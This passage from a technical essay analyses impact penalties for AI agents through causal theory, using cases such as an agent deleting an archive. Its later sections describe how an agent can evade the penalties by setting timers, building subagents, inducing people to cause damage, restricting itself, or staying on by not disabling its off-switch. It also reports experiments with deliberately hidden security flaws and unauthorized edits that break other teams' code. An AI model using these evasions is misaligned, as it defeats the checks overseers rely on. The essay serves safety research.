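"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" runs the baseline from the start of the episode and recommends against the stepwise version, which has a problem even with rollouts. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With stepwise rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline of doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In a baseline that runs from the start,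 the vase stays intact, so the agent avoids the penalty by closing the door. Both versions test counterfactual dependence, the stepwise one on the agent's last action and the other on everything the agent has done.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the baseline in causal terms. Doing nothing can have bad outcomes, they write, but "the agent does not cause these outcomes", and the baseline's role is to filter them out. This is right for an agent that did nothing, but it doesn't follow for an agent that brought about the same outcome itself. After 10:05 the reference agent can't reach any state that contains the archive, so every future task involving the archive gives no reward. An agent that erased the files at 10:00 therefore loses no reward on those tasks. The filter removes the outcome because the outcome did not depend on the agent, so "cause" in their explanation means dependence.

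### Listing permitted changes

Before attainable utility, Turner tried whitelisting, which looks at changes directly. The designer lists the changes that objects may undergo, and the agent receives a penalty for any change that isn't on the list. For instance, an egg might be allowed to become an omelette, but a vase might not be allowed to become shards. Applying the rule doesn't require imagining a world without the agent. If erasing an archive isn't on the list, the agent receives a penalty for doing it at 10:00 whether or not a job is waiting to erase it.

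That makes whitelisting the penalty closest to production, but its list doesn't distinguish changes by who made them. The agent is also penalized when the job erases the archive at 10:05, or when a person drops a vase. This gives it a reason to stop everyone else from acting, a problem that Turner called clinginess. The list also has to fit the setting, since putting a vase on a conveyor belt is ordinary work in a vase factory but a way of destroying it elsewhere.

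Turner then tried to penalize the agent only for effects it was responsible for. For every step of its plan, the agent simulates two futures. In one, it carries out the plan through that step and then does nothing. In the other, it stops one step earlier. An effect counts if it appears only in the longer version and also happens at the same moment when the agent carries out the whole plan. Because of the second condition, the agent isn't penalized for pushing a vase off a table and then catching it. The vase would break if the agent did nothing after the push, but it never breaks under the full plan.

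Under this rule, the agent receives the full penalty for the archive. The files vanish at 10:00 in one simulation and at 10:05 in the other, and Turner counts effects as the same only if they occur at the same time and in the same way. The penalty is now based on both what actually happened and what would have happened. However, it produces this result by describing events in fine detail, a repair that Hall rejects using the Smart Rock example. If the job were due to erase the same files in the same way at the same instant, the agent would receive no penalty. The rule therefore still tests for counterfactual dependence, using a more detailed description of the effect.

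Another weakness, which Turner acknowledged, is that an agent can escape the penalty by getting a person to do the damage, because he designed the rule to exclude other people's choices from the agent's impact. Penalizing the agent for people's reactions as well would bring back clinginess. He suspected that this trade-off was fundamental, since avoiding it would require a rule that distinguishes coercing a person from merely doing something the person responds to.

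### Penalties on language-model agents

The grid worlds in these experiments are small enough for a program to compute what the agent could still achieve. Nobody can do that for a coding agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility by replacing the *Q*-values with ratings from weaker models that review the agent's work. They call these reviewers overseers. For a candidate action *a*, the penalty is

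*Δ*(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *qᵢ*(*s*, *a₀*)|

where *qᵢ* is the rating from overseer *i* and *a₀* is an action that the designer has marked as safe. The system then picks the action with the highest *U* − *λΔ*, where *U* is the main agent's own score for the action.

After each choice, the system adds *η*(*ℓ* − *α*) to the weight *λ*, where *ℓ* is 1 if the choice did harm and 0 if not, *α* is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and *η* is a step size. With *η* at 0.3 and *α* at 0.05, a harmful choice raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so *λ* holds steady when about one choice in twenty does harm.

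Overman and Bayati tried this on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real software issues. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with different limits on how long it could work. Half the time, they told it to hide a security flaw in the patch with the most generous limit. The patch with the tightest limit was always written honestly and served as *a₀*. Ten overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated every patch after each seeing four random files from its codebase.

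| Choice of patch | Patches with a hidden flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the tightest limit | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, *α* = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, *α* = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most generous limit | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches is weak evidence of the overseers' judgment, because adjusting *λ* keeps it close to the target even when their ratings are poor. A better measure is how many issues get solved at a given rate of flawed patches. A designer who ignored the overseers and took the most generous patch on a random 9% of issues and the tightest on the rest would also let through about 5% flawed patches, and would solve about 13.5% of the issues. The overseers raised the share solved by less than one percentage point. They look more useful in a text-adventure game with moral choices, where a target of 0.15 cut the rate of ethical violations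 from 21.5% to 12.7% and left the average reward about the same, at 55.5 compared with 54.0.

Because the game has no option of doing nothing, this penalty compares the agent's choice with *a₀*, the option with the fewest violations. An agent that picks the least bad of several harmful options therefore incurs no penalty. The comparison has the form of a dependence test, but it uses reviewers' ratings of the two options. An overseer who spots a flaw in a patch will mark it down even if a colleague was about to introduce the same flaw, so a backup who would have caused the same harm doesn't cancel the penalty as it does in a rollout. The penalty takes the absolute value of the difference in ratings, so, oddly, a patch that the overseers consider much safer than *a₀* is penalized as much as one they consider less safe by the same amount.

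In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put a penalty into the prompt. In their experiment, two agents share a code repository, each with its own task and files. One agent needs a change to a file the other owns, and under the rules such requests must go to a reviewer who has stopped responding. The owner often makes the change anyway, which Choudhury and colleagues call a favour. In the tasks they used to test the penalty, the obvious change breaks a service owned by a team with no agent present, but a more careful change would break nothing.

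Each agent earned 10 points for every hidden test that its work passed. With the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for every failed test belonging to the absent teams, and the prompt kept a running record of these losses. The researchers ran GPT-6-Luna through 20 sequences of ten tasks. With the penalty, the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. There were 68 harmful favours in 200 tasks without the penalty and 34 with it. In some cases the agents found safer ways to help, such as adding a separate setting instead of raising a limit that every service shared. In another, the owner withheld a harmless favour.

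The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because these agents also learned after every task what they had broken. Choudhury and colleagues gave agents reports of the failures without deducting points. The harmful share fell to 25.5%, or to 20.7% when the report identified the exact edit responsible, and favours became more common instead of rarer. With one model and 20 sequences in each condition, the trial can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the information.

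The penalty uses a starting-state baseline. All the tests passed at the start, so both agents are penalized for every failure, whichever of them caused it. This causes little trouble in the experiment because nothing else alters the code, which is the condition that Krakovna and colleagues attached to that baseline. In a live repository, the agents would also be penalized for failures caused by other people's commits.

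Choudhury and colleagues use the but-for test of causation when they score harm. They undo the favour, leave everything else in place, and count the favour as harmful if the absent team's tests pass again. They also tried telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed, which works more like a whitelist. In a separate set of runs, this instruction cut favours from 86% of tasks to none, but the agents that depended on those favours couldn't finish their tasks.

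The table sorts the penalties by the comparison each one makes.

| Penalty | Comparison | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline, with any measure | The current state with the state at the start | Neither |
| Armstrong and Levinstein | Forecasts with the AI switched on and with it never on | Dependence on the AI's existence |
| Inaction baseline | The current state with the state after doing nothing since the start | Dependence on all the agent's actions |
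| Stepwise inaction, no rollouts | The next state with the state after one noop | Dependence on the last action, one step ahead |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | The two futures that follow if the agent then does nothing | Dependence on the last action, further ahead |
| Attainable utility (Turner and colleagues) | What the agent could earn after acting and after a noop | Dependence, of abilities instead of events |
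| Future tasks (Krakovna and colleagues) | The agent's distance to each goal with that of an idle reference agent | Dependence on all the agent's actions |
| Whitelisting | Each change to an object with a list of permitted changes | Nearest to production, but blind to who made the change |
| Turner's responsibility rule | The plan up to each step with the plan stopped one step earlier, counting only effects that happen | Dependence, with effects described finely |
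| Overman and Bayati | Overseers' ratings of an action and of a designated safe action | Dependence in form, of ratings instead of events |
| Points penalty of Choudhury and colleagues | Failing tests after the task with none failing before it | Neither |

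## Preempted backups and harm that would have happened anyway

The but-for test that most impact penalties apply fails when something else would have done the same damage, as the scheduled job would have in the archive case. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause brings about an effect that a backup would otherwise have brought about. Following Lewis, they distinguish early from late preemption by when the backup is cut off.

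### When the backup drops out

In early preemption, something cuts the backup off before it can run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two assassins who agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. Assassin A fires and kills him, and assassin B, who has seen A pull the trigger, holds his fire. Let *A* be 1 if A shoots, *B* be 1 if B shoots, and *D* be 1 if the dictator dies. B shoots only if A doesn't, so

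*B* = 1 − *A*

*D* = max(*A*, *B*)

In the actual case *A* is 1, *B* is 0 and *D* is 1. Setting *A* to 0 makes *B* equal to 1, and *D* is still 1. The dictator dies either way, so A's shot fails the but-for test.

In late preemption, the backup runs but arrives second. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, take an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him if he had still been alive. Let *H* be 1 if Batman has the heart attack, *C* be 1 if the cannonball hits him, *S* be 1 if he dies of the heart attack, *K* be 1 if the cannonball kills him, and *D* be 1 if he dies. Then

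*S* = *H*

*K* = min(*C*, 1 − *S*)

*D* = max(*S*, *K*)

With *H* and *C* both 1, *S* is 1, *K* is 0 and *D* is 1. Setting *H* to 0 makes *S* 0 and *K* 1, so Batman still dies and the heart attack fails the test. On a popular account of harm, an event harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. This account implies that the heart attack did Batman no harm, which Beckers and colleagues find counterintuitive. They count the heart attack as a cause by holding *K* at its actual value of 0, the same method Halpern used for Billy's rock.

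Their other example of late preemption is a military drone that can't tell two neighboring camps apart. One holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone considers only the refugees' interests and bombs one of the camps, which turns out to be the refugees'. Beckers and colleagues say that the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway.

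If the rebels saw the explosion and called off their attack, the case would be closer to early preemption, because the bombing would have stopped the backup attack before it started. The but-for verdict would be the same, since the refugees would die with or without the bombing.

### Lewis's chain of dependence

Lewis designed his original 1973 theory to handle backups like assassin B. As Collins, Hall and Paul state it in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, an event *c* causes an event *e* if *e* depends on *c* directly, or if a series of actual events connects them, each depending on the one before.

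A's bullet in mid-air is an event of this kind. It would not have been there if A hadn't fired. By the time it was in the air, B had already decided not to shoot, so without the bullet the dictator would have lived. The death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on A's shot, so A's shot is a cause. This works only if we don't reason backwards from the missing bullet to the conclusion that A never fired, in which case B would have fired instead. Structural equations rule out this reasoning, since intervening on one variable leaves everything before it unchanged.

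The archive case has an early and a late version. Let *C* be 1 if the agent sends the delete command, *E* be 1 if the storage system then erases the files, *J* be 1 if the job erases them, and *G* be 1 if the archive is gone at noon. In both versions, *E* = *C* and *G* = max(*E*, *J*). In the early version, the storage system cancels all pending jobs on an archive as soon as it accepts a command to delete it, so *J* = 1 − *C*. In the late version, the job runs at 10:05 and erases any files that remain, so *J* = 1 − *E*.

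| Intervention | *C* | *E* | *J*, early | *G*, early | *J*, late | *G*, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set *C* to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set *E* to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The command fails the but-for test in both versions. In the early version, though, the loss depends on the erasure and the erasure depends on the command, so Lewis's theory counts the command as a cause. In the late version, the loss doesn't depend on the erasure, because if the erasure had failed, the job would have found the files and deleted them. Adding more events between the command and the loss doesn't make the command a cause under the theory, because if any of them had failed, the archive would still have been gone by noon.

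The chain also relies on Transitivity, which makes Billy's attempt to stop Suzy a cause of the broken window. Lewis accepted results like this, while other philosophers took them as evidence that causation is not transitive.

A designer with a good simulator could write a penalty that follows the causal chain by testing what would have happened if each intermediate step had failed. The agent would be penalized for the whole archive in the early version and for only five minutes of it in the late version. That difference would be hard to justify, because the agent sent the same command and the customer lost the same files in both cases. The two versions differ only in how the storage system handles its schedule.

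### Deaths at 4:08 and 4:12

Another reply is that without the heart attack Batman would have died a millisecond later, and perhaps that would have been a different death. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim identifies an event by an object, a property and a time, so deaths at different times are different events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) places this view between coarser and finer ways of telling events apart. On Kim's view, the heart attack passes the but-for test for Batman's actual death, since that death would not have happened without it.

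Lewis objected that if the time of a death is essential to it, a doctor who delays a death also causes it. Suppose a patient who would have died at 4:08 lives until 4:12 because of the doctor's treatment. The death at 4:12 would not have happened without the treatment, so the doctor would have caused it.

Hall thinks this objection proves less than Lewis supposed. If the treatment had kept the patient alive for a year instead of four minutes, nearly everyone would agree that the later death was a different event, yet it would still sound wrong to say that the doctor caused it. Hall therefore suggests that the discomfort comes from thinking of what treatment generally does, or of which cause is most worth mentioning, rather than from being too strict about the time of death. His two concepts explain it more simply. The death at 4:12 depended on the treatment, but the treatment did not produce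 it.

A better objection to the timing reply is that many things affect when and how an event happens without seeming to cause it. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, eating dinner affects when the victim dies, so the timing reply would make dinner a cause of the death.

The timing reply can also miss real causes. Besides Yablo's Smart Rock, Collins and colleagues describe two signals travelling towards the same target, where the one that arrives first also slows the other down. Without the first signal, the second would have arrived at exactly the moment the first did. The first signal sets off the target but makes no difference to whether, when or how the target goes off.

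In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) accepted that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails when there are backups, and he replaced his earlier repairs with a new theory. On this theory, causation depends on whether small changes in one event would have changed whether, when or how the other happened. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas a similar change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. In the archive case, moving the agent's command from 10:00 to 10:02 would have moved the loss to 10:02, while moving the job from 10:05 to 10:08 would have changed nothing. But moving the job to 9:55 would have changed the time of the loss, so Lewis has to treat this change as too large to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Billy, who could have thrown before Suzy, and notes that the theory needs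 a way to measure which changes are small enough.

### What an agent pays for a doomed archive

A penalty doesn't need to settle whether a loss at 10:00 and a loss at 10:05 are the same event. It can put a price on the five minutes between them, and this is in effect what inaction rollouts do. With steps of one minute and a deviation of 1, the rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues put that price at 1 − *γ⁵*. Now let *V*, the value of a state, be 100 while the archive exists and 0 once it is gone. If the job is due in *n* minutes, the penalty for deleting the archive is

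100(1 − *γⁿ*)

which comes to about 4.9 for a job due in five minutes when *γ* is 0.99. With the job due in 60 minutes it would be about 45, and with no job it would be 100. The table adds some other cases and a second discount.

| When the job is due | Penalty with *γ* = 0.99 | Penalty with *γ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| In the same minute | 0 | 0 |
| In 5 minutes | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| In 60 minutes | 45.3 | 5.8 |
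| In 24 hours | 100.0 | 76.3 |
| Never | 100 | 100 |

The agent is therefore penalized only for hastening the loss. If deleting the archive earned it 10 points of task reward, and the scale *β* were 1, it would delete an archive that had five minutes left and spare one that had an hour. With a discount of 0.999, it would delete even the archive with an hour left, and the customer's interests don't determine which of the two discounts is correct.

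The agent receives the same penalty in the early and late versions of the archive case. In both, the archive is missing from 10:00 in the rollout that follows the deletion, and from 10:05 in the rollout that follows inaction. *V* is the same whether the storage system cancelled the job or the job ran and found nothing. A designer could add the job's run to the description of the state, but the measure would then penalize the agent for the cancelled job as a separate change, which has little to do with who erased the archive.

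An agent can create the same situation as the two competing signals. Suppose its command erases an archive and, by occupying the disk, holds up another job that would have erased the archive in the same minute. The rollouts with and without the command are identical, so the penalty is 0 even though the agent erased the files.

### The winding road

The agent that spills coffee on the winding road also receives no penalty, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, because a noop would have crashed the car. With rollouts, it would be penalized for the few seconds between the spill and the crash, just as it is penalized for the archive's last five minutes.

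The crash resembles a preempted backup, but the job was going to run at 10:05, whereas the car was not going to crash, because the agent did not intend to let go of the wheel. Let *W* be 1 if the agent steers, *P* be 1 if it knocks over the cup, and *Q* be 1 if there is coffee on the seat. Then *Q* = max(*P*, 1 − *W*). The agent steers and knocks over the cup, so *W*, *P* and *Q* are all 1. Setting *P* to 0 and leaving *W* at 1 makes *Q* equal to 0, so the spill passes the but-for test. A noop sets both *W* and *P* to 0, and then *Q* is 1 because of the crash.

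The problem in this case is the noop comparison rather than counterfactual dependence. The noop removes the agent's steering along with its carelessness, and removing the steering hides the effect of the carelessness. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better inaction baseline, such as following the road, but add that this is hard to define without referring to the task. Starting the comparison before the trip would also work for the coffee, since the car would still be in the garage and the cup upright. But that baseline brings back the incentive to offset. The agent would be penalized for moving the car as long as the car was away from home, even if the task was to move it.

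### Whether doomed harm is a reason to hold back

The archive case can't be explained away like this, because the job was real. The best defence of the low penalty is that harm that will happen anyway gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. Suppose that a live database will fail at 10:02 unless the agent frees some disk space, and that saving the database is worth 50. Deleting the doomed archive would free enough space. With a penalty of 4.9, the agent deletes the archive and saves the database. With a penalty of 100 for producing the loss, it would leave the archive alone, the database would fail, and three minutes later the job would erase the archive too. The customer's only gain would be keeping the archive for five more minutes.

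Hall gave the same advice to the player who cares only about winning and whose team will win if he stays on the bench. Some philosophers go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Northcott's argument that preemption doesn't even undermine the view that causation is dependence. The defence of the penalty doesn't need that claim, only a correct forecast of what will happen otherwise and the assumption that a choice should be based on what depends on it.

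Whether the drone should drop the bomb depends on the forecast chance that the rebels' attack will succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 refugees, and the drone has a 20% chance of picking the rebels' camp. If the attack is certain to succeed, 1,000 refugees die if the drone leaves both camps alone, and 800 die on average if it bombs. Any chance of hitting the rebels then makes the bombing worthwhile for the refugees. But if the attack has only a 70% chance of succeeding, holding back leads to 700 deaths on average, so the drone should not drop the bomb.

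A penalty can account for such uncertainty if the probability is known. If the archive job has a probability *p* of running, the penalty for deleting the archive five minutes early becomes 100(1 − *pγ⁵*). That is 4.9 when the job is certain to run, 14.4 when *p* is 0.9, and 52.5 when *p* is 0.5. The recursive method that Krakovna and colleagues used for rollouts assumes a deterministic world, so a designer would have to average over many simulated futures instead. That takes more computation, but the defence still holds, because an unreliable backup still reduces the penalty, only by less.

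A mistaken forecast is more serious. Krakovna and colleagues computed the results of inaction with a perfect model of their small worlds. Nobody has a perfect model of a company's storage, and an agent that looks for deletions with low penalties will tend to find the model's mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 archives, of which 50 are due for deletion in five minutes. The model correctly predicts 45 of these deletions and wrongly predicts that 19 of the other 950 archives will also be deleted. Its predictions are correct for nearly 98% of the archives. If each deletion earns the agent 10 points, it will delete only the 64 archives that the model predicts will be deleted anyway. Nineteen of the 64, or about 30%, would have survived. The agent's penalty for deleting each of these 19 is 4.9, when it should be 100.

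This happens because the penalty is small for destroying things that the model predicts will be lost anyway, so the agent directs its destructive work at them. That choice is reasonable when the prediction is right, as when people take spare parts from a car on its way to the scrapyard. But destroying something early also removes the last chance to save it. An engineer might have noticed the 10:05 job and cancelled it, and a rollout accounts for this only if the model predicts the engineer's actions as well as the job. The incentive is worse for an agent that can set up the backup itself.

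Not knowing the schedule causes less trouble than it might seem to. Suppose an agent trains on many storage systems where 30% of the archives are due for deletion in five minutes, and it can't see which ones. Its average penalty for deleting an archive is 0.3 × 4.9 + 0.7 × 100, or about 71.5. It will therefore avoid most deletions, and the discount it learns matches how often the backup exists. The discount would be wrong only if the agent later worked somewhere with fewer scheduled deletions.

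### Guiding a choice and assigning responsibility

Defending dependence as a guide to choice does not settle whether the agent is responsible for what it did. Beckers and colleagues separate the two questions with the example of an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the alert would give him ten seconds to react and the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. If it had done nothing, he would have hit the stationary car and been injured much more severely.

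Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, their definition implies that the car harmed him, because they again hold fixed the fact that he never hit the stationary car. Their stricter notion of harm also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. Steering into the fence does not meet that condition, so the manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob but was justified in doing so.

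Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have swerved around the stationary car if his car had alerted him. This adds alerting Bob to the model as a third option, and steering into the fence was harmful compared with that option, even in the strict sense. A noop baseline compares the agent's action only with doing nothing, so "it would have happened anyway" means only that it would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In the archive case, the agent could also have told the customer about the 10:05 job, and the customer could have copied the files.

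An act can also look different before and after its outcome is known. In Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"*, someone throws a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one designed to produce the same effect. The unreliable system happens to work. Throwing the switch made the effect less likely, but Lewis says it caused the effect by starting the chain of events that led there. Suppose an agent cancels a deletion job that has a 95% chance of working and issues its own command, due at the same time, that has a 60% chance. The archive's chance of survival rises from 5% to 40%, so a penalty on expected losses would be zero. If the command succeeds, the agent has still erased the archive, and the owner may reasonably ask why the agent issued a delete command.

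The difference between early and late preemption matters to an investigation after the event, even though it doesn't affect the penalty. In the late version, the logs show that the job started at 10:05 and found no files, which is good evidence that it would have erased them. In the early version, the job never ran, so an investigator can only estimate whether it would have worked. If that depended on pure chance, there may be nothing more to find out. Lewis denies that there is any fact about what a chancy process would have done beyond the probabilities. On his view, no record could confirm or refute the claim that the archive would have been lost anyway, though the record of the agent's own deletion would be just as clear.

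## Backup causes that the agent sets up itself

If the agent, rather than the company, had scheduled the job that would have erased the archive at 10:05, few people would accept "the archive was doomed anyway" as an excuse. That excuse still works under some impact penalties, because they compare outcomes with a baseline that already includes the agent's earlier actions.

### A timer with five steps to run

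Suppose an agent in a small simulated world starts a timer and then takes the noop at every step. Five steps later, the timer erases an archive worth 100, which nothing else threatens. Let *T* be 1 if the agent starts the timer and *G* be 1 if the archive ends up gone. Then *G* = *T*, and setting *T* to 0 saves the archive, so starting the timer passes the but-for test. The agent's penalty depends on which of its actions the baseline replaces and how far ahead the comparison runs. The table uses a discount of 0.99 and counts only the archive's value.

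| Comparison | On starting the timer | While the timer runs | Each step once the archive is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last action with a noop, no rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last action with a noop, with rollouts | 95.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything since the start with inaction | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Without rollouts, the agent is never penalized for the loss of the archive. Just after the agent starts the timer, the archive exists both in the actual state and in the state that a noop would have led to. From then on the agent takes only noops, so the actual and baseline states are identical, including when the archive disappears.

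With rollouts, the agent pays when it starts the timer. One simulated future loses the archive after five steps and the other keeps it for good, so the penalty is

100(1 − *γ*)(*γ⁵* + *γ⁶* + …) = 100*γ⁵*

or about 95.1. After that the agent takes only noops, the two futures coincide, and it pays nothing more. The missing 4.9 is the value of the archive's last five steps, and it is also what the agent paid earlier for erasing an archive that the company's job would have erased five minutes later. Preparing a backup therefore gains the agent almost nothing here. If it starts the timer and erases the archive itself at the next step, with four steps left, it pays 95.1 and then 100(1 − *γ⁴*), or 3.9.

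If the baseline is inaction from the start, the baseline world never contains the timer. The agent's penalty is zero while the archive exists and 100 at every step after it is gone. Over an endless episode, with the same discount of 0.99, these penalties total about 9,510 when discounted to the step at which the timer starts. That is 100 times the rollout penalty, but the factor is 1/(1 − *γ*), so a designer can allow for it when setting *β*.

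If the baseline is inaction from the start, a backup can spare the agent a penalty only if it would have existed without the agent, as the company's job would have. Rollouts give nearly the same result, because the agent is penalized for making its own backup before that backup lowers any later penalties. Without rollouts, a comparison with inaction at only the last step treats both kinds of backup alike.

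Timing can still defeat the two better versions. Turner and colleagues' planning agents compared rollouts only at step nine, so a timer set for step twelve would incur no penalty if the measure were simply the archive's value. Comparing against inaction from the start, without rollouts, leaves a similar gap. If the episode ends at step four while the timer is still running, the agent has incurred no penalty.

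As with the front door left open to the wind, rollouts give the agent no reason to undo what it has started, and here they can even penalize it for doing so. Suppose the agent decides to cancel the timer one step after starting it. If it did nothing, the archive would be lost four steps later, so a measure that counts every change adds a penalty of 100γ⁴, or about 96.1, to the 95.1 the agent received for starting the timer. A measure that counts only losses adds no penalty for cancelling, but it doesn't remove the earlier one.

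The but-for test can fail when the agent sets up a backup cause and then acts before the backup does. Let *B* be 1 if the agent sets up a job that erases the archive only if the agent hasn't, *A* be 1 if the agent erases the archive, *J* be 1 if the job does, and *G* be 1 if the archive is gone. Then *J* = min(*B*, 1 − *A*) and *G* = max(*A*, *J*). The agent does both, so *B* and *A* are 1, *J* is 0 and *G* is 1. If only *A* were 0, the job would erase the archive, and if only *B* were 0, the agent would still erase it, so neither act passes the test alone. If the agent had done nothing from the start, both *A* and *B* would be 0 and the archive would survive.

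Under Beckers and Vennekens's combined definition, the deletion does not count as a cause here, just as it did not when somebody else had set up such a job. The job can't count as a cause either, because it never ran.

### When the backup is the agent's next move

An agent's own later action can serve as a backup, without any device. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will enter a shutdown state unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. If it disables the switch at once, it can get a discounted total of 1/(1 − *γ*). If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next and get *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

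The difference is 1 whatever the discount. With the discount of 0.996 from their experiments, the two values are 250 and 249, so the agent's penalty is 1 for a change that would measure 250 against shutdown. The baseline replaces only the current action, and the auxiliary value assumes that the agent will pursue the auxiliary reward from the next step on. The agent can therefore stay on without disabling the switch now. Their agent with the one-step comparison failed this test in the experiments. They propose holding the agent to noops for several steps in both futures, so that it does shut down in one of them.

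### Armstrong's subagent

A timer can do only what the agent set it to do. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) considers an agent that builds another agent instead. His grid world contains a blue button, which gives a reward of 1 the first time a robot steps on it, and a red button, which the designer uses to measure impact. The penalty is attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward, given the first time any robot steps on the red button. The agent starts eight moves from the red button, so the most discounted auxiliary reward it could get is *γ⁸*. Parts for a second robot lie beside the agent.

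With a last-step baseline, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It assembles the second robot, leaving off the legs. Its own quickest way to the red button is still to walk there, so its attainable reward is the same as if it had paused, and it pays nothing.
2. It programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and whatever the agent likes after that.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the robot on. During the two idle turns the robot can neither help nor hinder the agent on its way to the button, so the penalty is still zero.
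4. It takes the noop for ever. The actual state is now always the baseline state, and the robot can go anywhere.

So far the robot works like the timer, with a cleverer mechanism. Armstrong then has the robot respond to what the agent does. A subagent could leave the agent's abilities intact whenever the agent behaves as the rollouts assume, and act freely otherwise. This fails if the rollouts consist of noops, because the agent is also taking noops and the subagent can't tell the two situations apart.

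Armstrong first rated whole penalties as safe or unsafe against subagents. Krakovna replied that he should judge the baseline and the deviation measure separately, because his table mixed their effects. Armstrong took up this suggestion in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. With a last-step baseline and an agent that takes only noops, the penalty is the distance between a state and itself, which is zero on any measure. In a random world some distance may remain, but only by chance. With a baseline of inaction from the start, the agent's actions don't change the baseline, so the distance can grow even while the agent takes only noops. If the measure is a list of facts about the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's air pressures and share prices, the penalty counts the subagent's changes in full.

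Krakovna expected attainable utility to be safe too with a baseline of inaction from the start, but Armstrong's grid world suggests otherwise. The baseline value in that world stays at *γ⁸*. If the penalty counts only gains in ability, the agent is penalized whenever it is fewer than eight moves from the red button, which rules out the short corridor to the blue one. The long way round takes 28 turns. A subagent can take the short corridor in nine, so building one gives a higher reward if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. With a discount of 0.99 and ten turns of building, the reward is about 0.83 instead of 0.75.

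When the subagent is one move from the red button, it could earn 0.99 there. The agent is still at its starting point and could earn only 0.92, as before. This loophole arises because the penalty measures only what the agent itself can do, and it has nothing to do with backups.

Armstrong's summary of which penalties a subagent can neutralize looks like this:

| What the measure tracks | Last-step baseline | Inaction from the start |
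|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Neutralized | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities, as in relative reachability | Neutralized | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities, half of attainable utility | Neutralized | Mostly neutralized |

### What the subagent costs

Besides spending time building the subagent, the agent has to give up control of it. If the agent could shout "go south" and the subagent obeyed, the agent would be one move from pressing the red button and would be penalized. So it must program the subagent early and make the program hard to change. The subagent can't step on the red button either, because the agent could then earn the auxiliary reward by waiting. Armstrong describes the result as a weaker rule, because the subagent only has to avoid pressing the button, while the agent must not gain the power to press it.

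If the penalty counts losses in attainable reward as well as gains, the agent can't cripple itself to equip the subagent without being penalized. In a version where the red button is 15 moves away and the agent has the only legs, giving them away cuts its attainable reward from *γ¹⁵*, about 0.86, to zero, unless the subagent still takes orders from the agent.

Krakovna replied, in the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that a last-step baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, not only those of subagents. With rollouts, the simulated future includes the subagent's behavior, and the agent is penalized for creating it if that behavior earns any auxiliary reward. The designer could ensure this by including a reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent's creation. Armstrong objected that the penalty also has to exceed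 that of the alternatives. Doing nothing always has a lower penalty, but designers set the penalty low enough for the agent to do something useful, and creating a subagent that controls its effects finely may incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the job. Krakovna accepted that the comparison matters. She added that the agent may benefit from creating a subagent because rollouts can penalize the agent repeatedly for small corrections, such as each turn of the wheel on the winding road, while a subagent can make those corrections without adding to the penalty.

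I doubt the proposed auxiliary reward would settle this, since almost anything the agent does leads to a new state and would earn that reward too. Both sides argue from worked examples, and neither ran an experiment.

The same trick works without a second robot. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong gives a robot a short route of 8 steps, which passes within three squares of the red button, and a long one of 46 steps. If the robot can temporarily block itself from moving south, it is penalized once for the lost ability and then takes the short route without further penalty. It gives up an option it would not have used, so that the measure no longer registers its approach to the button. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the problem to penalties defined by the best the agent could do, not to resetting the baseline at every step.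 Turner thought that solving this problem would bring the subagent problem much closer to a solution, though he noted that such self-restriction is sometimes welcome, as when an agent gains one narrow ability instead of general power.

### Switching the agent off midway

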